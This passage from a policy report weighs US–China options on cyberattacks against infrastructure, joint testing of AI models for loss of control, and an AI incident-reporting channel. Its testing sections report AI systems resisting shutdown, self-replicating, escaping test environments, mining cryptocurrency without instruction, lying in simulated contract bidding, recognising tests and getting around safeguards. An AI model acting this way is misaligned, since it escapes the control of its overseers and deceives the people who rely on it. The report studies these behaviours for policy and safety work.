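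The deal deliberately banned spying for only one purpose and left political and military spying alone. The two countries also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial meetings twice a year and set up a hotline.

Break-ins did fall. FireEye, an American security company, counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it thought were based in China. Those groups were active in about 60 networks a month at the start of that period and fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. In early 2018 American intelligence agencies still said that Chinese hacking of private industry was well below its level before the deal.

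FireEye's figures show that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met, so it is hard to give them all the credit. By then American investigators had exposed some of the hackers by name. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients. The decline may also have been smaller than the figures suggest. Responsibility for much of this hacking moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding, so FireEye may have missed more of their break-ins.

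The agreement did not last, at least according to Washington. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts to hack American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the weeks after the announcement, beginning the next day. Trump administration and Chinese officials renewed the commitment in 2017. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA) said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, and the next month the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied violating the agreement. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials now believe the episode put their companies at a disadvantage, which will make it harder to win support for a similar agreement.

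The deal probably helped for a year or two, mostly because Beijing had a good reason to avoid sanctions before a state visit. An infrastructure pledge would need similar pressure to last much longer than that.

### Volt Typhoon and the accusations against the NSA

In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls Volt Typhoon, had entered infrastructure networks in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that the hackers had got into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies assessed with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to disrupt equipment in a crisis or war. They said the activity did not look like ordinary spying, since the targets had little intelligence value.

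Beijing denies that it is behind Volt Typhoon. A Chinese government computer-virus centre published several reports in 2024 claiming that Volt Typhoon was a criminal gang and that American agencies had invented the link with China.

Chinese officials reportedly sounded different in private. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a senior Chinese foreign ministry official had connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. Americans in the room took this as an indirect admission and a warning. The newspaper's unnamed sources called the remarks ambiguous, so the account is weak evidence of what Beijing would say on the record. If it is accurate, though, China sees the intrusions as a way to deter the United States and is unlikely to give them up for a sentence in a joint statement.

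China makes similar accusations. In 2022 it blamed the NSA for hacking a university in Xi'an that does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they called NSA agents and accused them of attacking the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, on which communications, finance and power networks depend. American officials have generally neither confirmed nor denied such claims. Outsiders can do little to check them, but it would be surprising if American agencies had no access to Chinese infrastructure. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid.

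### Would an infrastructure pledge hold?

Such an agreement would do fairly well on attribution. People notice a power outage immediately, so the victim only has to find out who caused it. France took 29 days to publicly attribute an attack to Iran, and Microsoft had privately reached the same view at least two weeks earlier. In the repeated game set out earlier, a government that weighs the next quarter at 0.8 of the present one keeps its word if it expects to be caught within nine months, which is much longer than France took.

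AI could make it slower to identify attackers. The French agencies linked the attack to Iran through the infrastructure the hackers used, a pattern familiar from earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. Groups that rely on the same model may leave more similar traces, and weaker groups may become capable of attacks that would once have suggested a large state was responsible. A third country that wanted to damage relations between Washington and Beijing would also find it easier to imitate one of them. Victims can rarely tell whether AI played any part. In the French case, officials agree on the culprit but still argue about the model. A government accused of breaking a pledge limited to AI could deny having used it, so, as with nuclear command, the text should cover all cyberattacks.

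The intrusions already in place are a much bigger difficulty. Volt Typhoon was inside some networks for five years, or 20 quarters. In the game, restraint would survive a delay that long only if each side valued the next quarter about 97% as much as the present one, which is a lot of patience to expect from rivals. A government also could not prove that it had withdrawn. Listing its intrusions would reveal its methods and sources, and the other side still could not be sure the list was complete. If a pledge ignored existing intrusions, each side could break it within minutes.

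The intrusions are valuable because of a possible war over Taiwan. American forces would reach that war through Guam and Hawaii, where their bases buy electricity, water and communications largely from civilian suppliers. Chinese planners have good reason to want those supplies to fail in the first days. American planners would likewise want to disable the ports and railways supporting an invasion fleet, and in July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations under the command responsible for the Pacific. The laws of war allow such attacks when a civilian facility makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A peacetime pledge would therefore lapse around the start of a war, when it would matter most.

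The two governments could shorten the list to targets with almost no military value, such as hospitals, blood banks and the safety systems of nuclear power stations. Drinking water is a doubtful candidate, because Volt Typhoon has already broken into water utilities. A short list would be worth having, especially if both governments said it applied in wartime too, but it would do nothing about the intrusions that worry Washington most.

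### Would a human-decision rule help?

A rule requiring a human decision before an AI agent runs an offensive cyber operation looks easier, because both governments already talk about keeping humans in control of weapons. But neither has said whether a cyberattack counts as one of the "major" military operations that Bessent described after Shenzhen, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber capabilities.

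Both governments have a selfish reason to want the rule, because cyber weapons have spread beyond their makers' control before. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread around the world, cost companies about $10 billion by the White House's estimate, and reached Russian firms too. An AI agent that picks its own targets could cause similar harm without anyone intending it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real organisations during tests.

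However, the rule would prohibit very few attacks. GTG-1002's operators made four to six decisions per campaign, so they could have claimed to be complying, as could whoever ordered the French sabotage. A commander might also approve, years in advance, an agent that sits in a rival's grid and acts if it loses contact with its operators. The Lima pledge leaves the same loophole open.

The victim of a cyberattack, like the victim of a drone strike, would see the damage but not who had approved it. Militaries also have a reason to resist a rule requiring human approval, since defenders who have to throw out a fast-moving intruder will want software that acts without waiting. It makes sense for each government to impose such a rule on its own forces, and a joint statement might help the officials who want one, but it would not make either country much safer from the other.

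### The agreement against criminals and other private users

An agreement on non-state actors is the option least affected by all three difficulties. It wouldn't require either government to admit or remove an intrusion, it wouldn't limit either country's plans for Taiwan, and the two governments could act on a warning without first settling which state, if any, was behind the attack. It also fits the shared protocols on non-state actors that Bessent proposed in September.

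The United States and China share an interest in limiting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In November 2023, a ransomware gang attacked the American arm of the state-owned ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. The attack harmed both Chinese and American institutions, and neither government had any reason to protect the gang.

The lesser-known cybercrime provisions of the Obama–Xi deal offer a loose precedent. Under them, ministers met three times before Obama left office, and Chinese police reportedly arrested some hackers whom American officials had identified. That cooperation faded along with the rest of the deal.

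An agreement could require each government to investigate attacks launched from its territory, which the 2015 norm already implies, and to pass on warnings about attacks in progress. It could also ask AI companies to share signs of criminal misuse. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China channel, has been sounding out Chinese officials on similar ideas, according to Asianet Newsable.

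Company reports would be harder to share. If the rule had existed in September 2025, Washington would have passed Anthropic's warning about GTG-1002 to Beijing, which Anthropic believed was behind the hacking. Private and state hackers are also hard to tell apart, in practice and in law. Leaked files from the Chinese company i-Soon showed in 2024 that it sold hacking services to police and intelligence agencies, and the French report says that Iran's unit worked through groups posing as vigilantes. Companies would probably have to share only reports of ordinary crime, such as ransomware and theft from banks, and leave out anything that might be a government's work.

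Sharing newly found software flaws would be a poor place to start, though the idea is attractive because AI is finding so many of them. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence uses the reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations.

Open-weight models are the other obstacle, as they are in biology, because a company cannot monitor how others use a model they run themselves. Beijing is unlikely to restrict open-weight models while American officials call Chinese models dangerous and Congress looks for ways to replace them.

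Testing models before their weights are released would be a less demanding commitment. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the American and British institutes published their assessment between those dates. An agreement could make such a gap standard, and long enough for testers in both countries to send the developer their results and for infrastructure operators to prepare. It could cover American open-weight models on the same terms.

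Chinese developers are already experimenting with removing the most dangerous material from training data, an approach such testers could examine. AISI assessed the same approach in open-weight protein models and found it effective, though retraining a model may undo it. Whether it works for cyberattacks is uncertain, because repairing a system and breaking into it require much of the same knowledge.

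## Could they assess the risk of losing control of AI together?

Tests for loss of control measure what an AI system could do with nobody directing it, or against the wishes of the people directing it, while cyber tests of a new model mostly measure what a person could do with it. Laboratories in both countries already run tests for loss of control, often on the same models, and both governments said more about the risk in 2026 than in any earlier year. Exchanging testing practices, as Scott Bessent has proposed, would be a first official step towards comparing the laboratories' findings.

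### What the tests measure

Evaluators mainly look for four abilities:

- Working alone for long periods. METR, an American non-profit, gives AI agents tasks and measures how long a task they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024.
- Acquiring resources and copying itself. Evaluators check whether a system can obtain money, computing power and its own weights, start a working copy on another machine and keep it running.
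- Recognising a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators search that text for signs that the model has identified the scenario as artificial.
- Misleading overseers. This includes false claims about finished work and "sandbagging", where a system deliberately performs badly to hide an ability.

A high score usually shows what a system can do when told to, but not whether it would do the same thing unprompted. A single sentence in the instructions can change whether it does. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a new DeepSeek model. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers told it to allow the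 shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the push to finish a job could override caution. A model could behave this way without any wish to survive. Even 2 per cent would be worrying in an agent that people run thousands of times a day.

Low scores are just as easy to misread. A system may score low because it lacks the ability, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because its safety training led it to refuse.

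### What testers have found

The most quoted result comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues built two agents from open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, and told each to create a running copy of itself on the same device. Without human help, the Qwen agent succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the Llama agent in 5 of 10. Neither refused the instruction. In one failed attempt, an agent shut down the server running its own language model in response to a suspected conflict between two programs.

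The title claims more than the experiment showed. The researchers gave the order, supplied the hardware and started each agent in a folder that held all its own files. The agent didn't have to steal its weights, pay for a computer, get past any security or hide, the steps at which people would have a chance to stop it. The paper also describes an agent that copied itself to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had inserted code telling it to. With only ten attempts, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19 and 81 per cent.

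A Fudan follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends the approach by arguing that earlier studies had tested only parts of the task. Britain's AISI also tested parts, but chose the difficult ones. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining weights, acquiring computing power, installing the agent and keeping it running. The best model tested passed more than half of its attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine when AISI used the hardest version of each task. In December 2025 AISI reported that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. Because the tasks were simplified and the settings controlled, the figures are better evidence of the trend than of any system's ability to spread across the internet while people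 try to stop it.

Shanghai AI Laboratory works with Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, on a risk framework that uses yellow lines for early warnings and red lines for unacceptable outcomes. The first edition of its test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025), found that none of the recent frontier models tested had crossed a red line. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, and some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

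Fudan had announced seven months earlier that much weaker models were past the red line. The newer edition of the Shanghai report helps explain the contradiction, because it includes one of the same models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep a service available on a group of computers while an automatic process kept shutting parts of it down. They recorded whether an agent started any new copy and whether it set up a separate deployment that the process could not reach.

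| Test of Qwen2.5-72B | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan | A separate working copy on the same device | 90% |
| Shanghai | At least one new copy, anywhere | 80% |
| Shanghai | A separate deployment outside the one being shut down | 0% |

The first and last rows give opposite impressions of the same model. Across the 21 model versions in the Shanghai test, 18 started a new copy at least sometimes, but only seven ever moved to safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70 per cent of attempts. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The agents were also told to keep the service running, so starting a new deployment was arguably the right response. Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment, which did not ask for replication, is better evidence of models' tendency to replicate. Larger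 models in the same family replicated more, but some of the most capable models stayed within their limits, so the researchers concluded that capability alone does not determine risk.

Chinese models misled people about as readily as American ones in a March 2026 experiment, according to *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Agents bid for simulated contracts, and models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84 to 88 per cent of sessions. That rate rose by 12 to 20 percentage points once the agents could learn from earlier rounds. Because the contest rewarded winning, the results show how these systems behave under pressure more than in ordinary use.

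Testers have also begun to worry that models can tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by the lab Neo Research that, within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching their American rivals. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro as one of the lab's examples. Chow says the model remarked in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

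Some incidents have been real rather than staged. The developers of ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it had connected to an outside computer without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency before security systems stopped it. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment belonging to AISI, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American models have been involved in worse incidents. In the most serious, in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

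Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own. That is only mildly reassuring, because Chinese incidents might not be publicly reported, as Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters.

### How Beijing's language has changed

According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), the Chinese side treated loss of control as an academic question in Geneva in 2024, and Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, still maintains that it had no real interest in negotiating about shared risks. Chinese regulators started writing about the subject four months after Geneva, in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework said that nobody could rule out a future AI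 that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control.

The second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival. In May 2026 the regulator and two other bodies issued guidelines on agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

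Senior figures then took up the theme. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should always remain under human control, and repeated the point beside Trump at the White House in September. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, said that recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". Two weeks later, the standards committee TC260 released a third framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface says AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the pace and direction of that development will outrun human control. The framework also lists agents that deceive evaluators, conceal abilities and exploit weaknesses in isolated test environments.

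China's Global AI Governance Initiative used the phrase "under human control" in October 2023, before this sequence began. The newer texts are far more specific about how control might fail. They describe much the same dangers that Western evaluators test for, which gives the two sides something concrete to compare.

Beijing also remains suspicious of American motives. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September, and that the state newspaper China Daily called American executives' proposals to slow down a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The next day, Guo said countries should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Guo's two statements are compatible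 if Beijing accepts the danger but rejects a slowdown as the remedy. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the same risks, as quoted in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). This fits Jake Sullivan's view that Chinese concern would follow Chinese capability.

The frameworks remain voluntary. But Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, called the first of its kind in the world.

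### What Washington says

The American position depends on who is speaking and sometimes changes over time. On the morning of Xi's White House visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reports. Roytburg notes that he also claimed China agreed. Eight weeks later, when he announced the joint guardrails, Trump said super intelligence "may be too super", according to KJZZ. Shortly before Xi's visit, David Sacks, one of Trump's main AI advisers, had told Fox News that it would be impossible to check whether China kept any commitment on AI, because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

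Sacks was arguing against a slowdown, which would indeed be hard to check. Comparing test results doesn't require anyone to slow down, so his objection applies less to it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University (a different Sacks) told the same agency that the two presidents needed only to "create political space" by acknowledging risks to both countries. Bessent used some of that space in his September remarks on uncontrollable agents and his later proposal on testing. American policy still lags behind his statements, since neither the White House fact sheet of September nor Trump's account of the Shenzhen summit defines loss of control or says who would assess it.

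### Who would do the testing

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is the obvious American body to take part. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. It tests models under agreements with American developers. The Commerce Department has also instructed it to assess "adversary AI systems", which in practice mainly means Chinese ones, so its staff would need a political order before treating a Chinese laboratory as a partner.

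The nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University. The association mostly represents China in meetings abroad, while its members do the testing. Other Chinese groups have their own evaluations. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, for example, co-wrote *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a frontier-risk benchmark.

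Unlike CAISI, CnAISDA probably cannot speak for a government department. A technical exchange could still work, but exchanging confidential results would require an office in Beijing with the authority to make companies cooperate, most likely the internet regulator.

### Four levels of sharing

The two countries could share a little or a great deal, and could stop at any level.

| Level | What each side reveals | Who could do it | Main obstacle |
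|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange definitions and test methods | Its vocabulary, scoring rules and thresholds | CAISI and CnAISDA | Political permission |
| Run the same test on the same open-weight model | How well its testers work | CAISI and a laboratory in CnAISDA | Agreeing on the test, and fear of helping the other side |
| Report results on its own closed models | The abilities of its best systems | Developers, through CAISI and a Chinese regulator | Commercial secrecy, and no way to check |
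| Test together | Its methods in use, and possibly its models | Staff of both, perhaps in a third country | Espionage and export controls |

Exchanging definitions matters, as the contradictory results for Qwen2.5-72B show. The two sides would settle whether "replication" means a copy on the same machine or one that survives an attempt to delete it, and what score should prompt a developer to act. They would reveal very little, since both countries' testers already publish most of their methods, and Bucknall and colleagues put protocols in their safest category. The exchange could also include remedies. Liu and colleagues found that misleading examples making up 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data could make it dishonest on unrelated subjects, a warning any developer can use.

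### A shared test from start to finish

Running the same test on the same model is the first level that would produce new knowledge. It needs an open-weight model, which each side can download without anyone granting access. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open release also lets outside researchers check a developer's claims and repeat published work.

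Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory choose two models of moderate size, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Using one from each country keeps the exercise from looking like an accusation. Each team computes a digital fingerprint of the model files, a short code that changes if even one parameter changes, and the teams confirm that their codes match.

They adopt the Shanghai test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down the agent's service, and count a run as an escape if the agent sets up a separate deployment. One version of the instructions tells the agent to keep the service running, and a second adds that it must not create new copies. Each team runs each version 200 times on its own sealed computers. Before comparing results, the teams exchange fingerprints of them, so that neither can adjust its figures after seeing the other's.

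The numbers in this example are invented. The American team records 84 escapes in 200 attempts, or 42 per cent, for the ByteDance model under the first instruction, and the Chinese team records 58, or 29 per cent. If the two set-ups were equivalent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The teams compare logs and find that the Chinese software ended an attempt whenever a command ran slowly, while the American software waited. The Chinese team changes that setting, repeats the test and records 78 escapes, or 39 per cent. The remaining difference of three points could easily arise by chance.

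When the instructions forbid new copies, the two teams measure rates of 6 and 5 per cent. They now agree that the model can escape in this setting, and that it usually obeys an order not to but disobeys about one time in twenty. They publish the figures and explain why their original results differed.

This is useful in the way that agreeing on a unit of measurement is, though it tells neither government about the other's secret systems. If a Chinese laboratory later reports 30 per cent for a closed model, American officials will know what kind of test produced the number and how the same testers scored a model that Americans also tested. The work takes few resources, and the American and British institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can do it quickly, at least when they are allies.

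Tse and colleagues give Beijing another reason to be comfortable with such tests. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control more likely, so comparing open models on this risk would not by itself lead to demands for fewer open releases. Their reasoning deserves some caution because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models. Also, in RepliBench, obtaining the weights is one of the steps an escaping agent must manage, and an agent can simply download the weights of an open model.

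### Closed models

Reporting on closed models would matter more, because the most capable American systems are closed, but it would burden the two countries unequally. CAISI can already test most of the leading Chinese models without permission. Chinese testers can reach the best American models only through services that OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in China, although Shanghai AI Laboratory has evaluated several of them. Exchanging results on closed models would therefore give Beijing more new information than Washington, and American negotiators would probably want something else in return.

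The two governments would also doubt the information they received from each other. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either.

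Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers an AI service to the public, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But independent evaluators in China have no right to follow a model through training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such evaluators for American laboratories, but no American law requires them. If both countries had them, someone who did not work for the developer would at least have reviewed a reported score.

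Companies could start without their governments. The Korea Times column that quotes Xu argues that companies and researchers in both countries should have direct channels for sharing safety information. DeepSeek admitted in September that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards, and such channels would suit findings like this. Lawyers on both sides would want to know which details export controls cover before the companies talked.

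### The network that China has not joined

Governments already test AI models together, but China does not take part. In November 2024 the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran its first joint test on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises in 2025 tested AI agents in areas including fraud, leaks of sensitive data and cybersecurity. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

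China had no institute that could join when the network began, but CnAISDA appeared three months later. Admitting China now would need the consent of members who regard Chinese AI as a security problem. Roytburg reports that Beijing has been building its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

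The two sides could compare results without joining each other's groups. A Chinese laboratory could run one of the network's published tests on the same open-weight model and release its scores. Singapore could host a meeting about any differences in the scores. It has led several of the network's exercises, and in September it was considering an invitation to join the Chinese-led organisation.

### Does testing help the rival?

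The most serious argument against joint assessment is one Bucknall and colleagues raised about testing in general, that a rival can learn from it how to get more out of its own models. The Fudan work is evidence of this. Pan and colleagues largely followed the methods of OpenAI and Google, which had reported no ability to self-replicate in their own models, but they also asked the agent to plan three steps ahead and divide its reasoning into smaller parts. The models they tested replicated themselves, even though Pan and colleagues describe them as weaker.

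How much this objection matters depends on the level of sharing. Exchanging definitions reveals no techniques. In the example above, each team could use simple published software, since the aim is to agree on a measurement and not to find the model's limits. Joint testing of the best models would reveal such techniques, so the objection probably rules it out for now, at least between these two governments.

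Loss-of-control tests are also less sensitive than tests for biological weapons, because companies in both countries already train their models in the skills being measured, such as installing software and keeping a server running. Tests of whether an agent can evade oversight are the exception, because a published list of the ways agents have hidden from monitors could end up in a future model's training data, even though it would also help developers build better monitors. Testers could share how often an agent succeeded without sharing its methods.

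### Can anyone trust the results?

A developer can game a test by training a model on the questions, and a government can report a false score. The model itself may also behave better when the situation looks like a test, a possibility Fangcun raised about its own results.

Secret questions that change each time limit the first kind of cheating, and open weights deal with most of the second, since anyone can repeat the test. Nobody has a good answer to the third. Researchers can make the scenarios more realistic, and with open weights they can study what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. But a scenario that seems realistic this year may look artificial to next year's models.

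When a laboratory tests its own country's model, a worrying result therefore deserves more trust than a clean one. A report that the model copied itself or disabled a shutdown program is credible, because the laboratory had little reason to invent it. A clean result may mean only that the test was weak or that the model recognised it was being tested. Bad results that CAISI reports about Chinese models, or that Chinese laboratories report about American ones, deserve less trust than bad results about a laboratory's own country's models, because each side also has products to sell. If a Chinese team repeated a CAISI test on a DeepSeek model and got the same bad score, the two results together would be more convincing than either alone.

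## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

Shared tests could show both governments what a system might do before it causes harm. The incident channel is for cases that testing misses, such as an agent that has already left its test environment and entered a network in the other country. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up the channel, but by mid-November they had not said publicly how it would work, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

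In any design, a company would notice that something had gone wrong and tell its own government. An agency there would judge whether the event was serious enough to report to the other government, and a contact point would send the message. The other government would then have to read it, believe it and act.

### What companies must report at home

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries have some rules of this kind, though they were not written with a foreign government in mind.

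US states have set reporting rules before the federal government. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt. A model's deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

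No federal law imposes a general duty to report AI incidents. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, for classified tests of their cyberattack capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* stresses that participation is voluntary. The order also covers models being prepared for release, whereas some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that companies were still testing.

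China's national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require much faster reporting. If an incident is above the lowest of four grades, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report it and most other companies have four hours. A leak of more than a million people's personal data is above the lowest grade, as is a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A company that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest later.

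The American state laws require the developer whose system caused an incident to report it, while the Chinese rules put that duty mainly on the operator of the affected network. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company, the Chinese government could learn of the break-in from the victim days before the US government heard from the developer. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American company, the Chinese developer might have no clear duty to tell anyone.

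In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Elmgren and Koh call domestic reporting in both countries underdeveloped. They would start on the channel anyway, because waiting for mature domestic systems may take too long. That is reasonable as long as neither side treats the other's silence as a sign of guilt, since a government can't report incidents it hasn't been told about.

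### What should trigger an alert?

Experts who have proposed a trigger disagree about how much harm it should require. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse.

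A case from the spring of 2026 is a hard test for all of them. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine public and secret material, and the chatbot made the error. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found the mistake. Feng writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the account is CNN's.

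| Proposed trigger | Agent breaks into a foreign company and takes little | Chatbot error nearly leads to the boarding of a foreign ship | Agent shuts down a foreign hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No, since the military caught the error | Yes |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |

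Everyone would report the hospital case, but only after the damage had happened. Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings but also many more of them, and a contact point that receives fifty minor notices a month may overlook an important one. None of the triggers clearly covers the ship case, which perhaps came closest to a fight between the two armed forces. Even if one did, the United States would be very reluctant to tell Beijing how it had misread secret intelligence.

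The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which both the United States and China are parties, offers a useful way to set the threshold for reporting. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had kept that accident quiet for more than two days, until after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. Under the convention, a country must notify others when an accident has released radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. The duty to report therefore depends on the risk to other countries, even if the accident looks small at home.

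A similar rule for AI would require a notice whenever a system acting without authorisation had entered, or might have entered, a network in the other country. Cases that threaten life or an essential service would require an immediate alert, and the rest could go into a weekly written message. Elmgren and Koh also want tiers, and propose three to govern when and how officials use the channel.

It is less clear whether the channel should cover deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly adversarial incidents that one side attributes to a state, because the channel is not meant for attribution. But a victim seldom knows in the first days which kind of incident it is dealing with. Officials would therefore need to be free to ask about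 any intrusion, and to move the conversation elsewhere if an intelligence agency turned out to be responsible.

### Who would sit at each end?

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI is the government's main contact with the leading American developers and could ring them within minutes. China's foreign ministry would be the State Department's counterpart, with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Alternatively, the CAC could lead, so that messages reach technical staff sooner.

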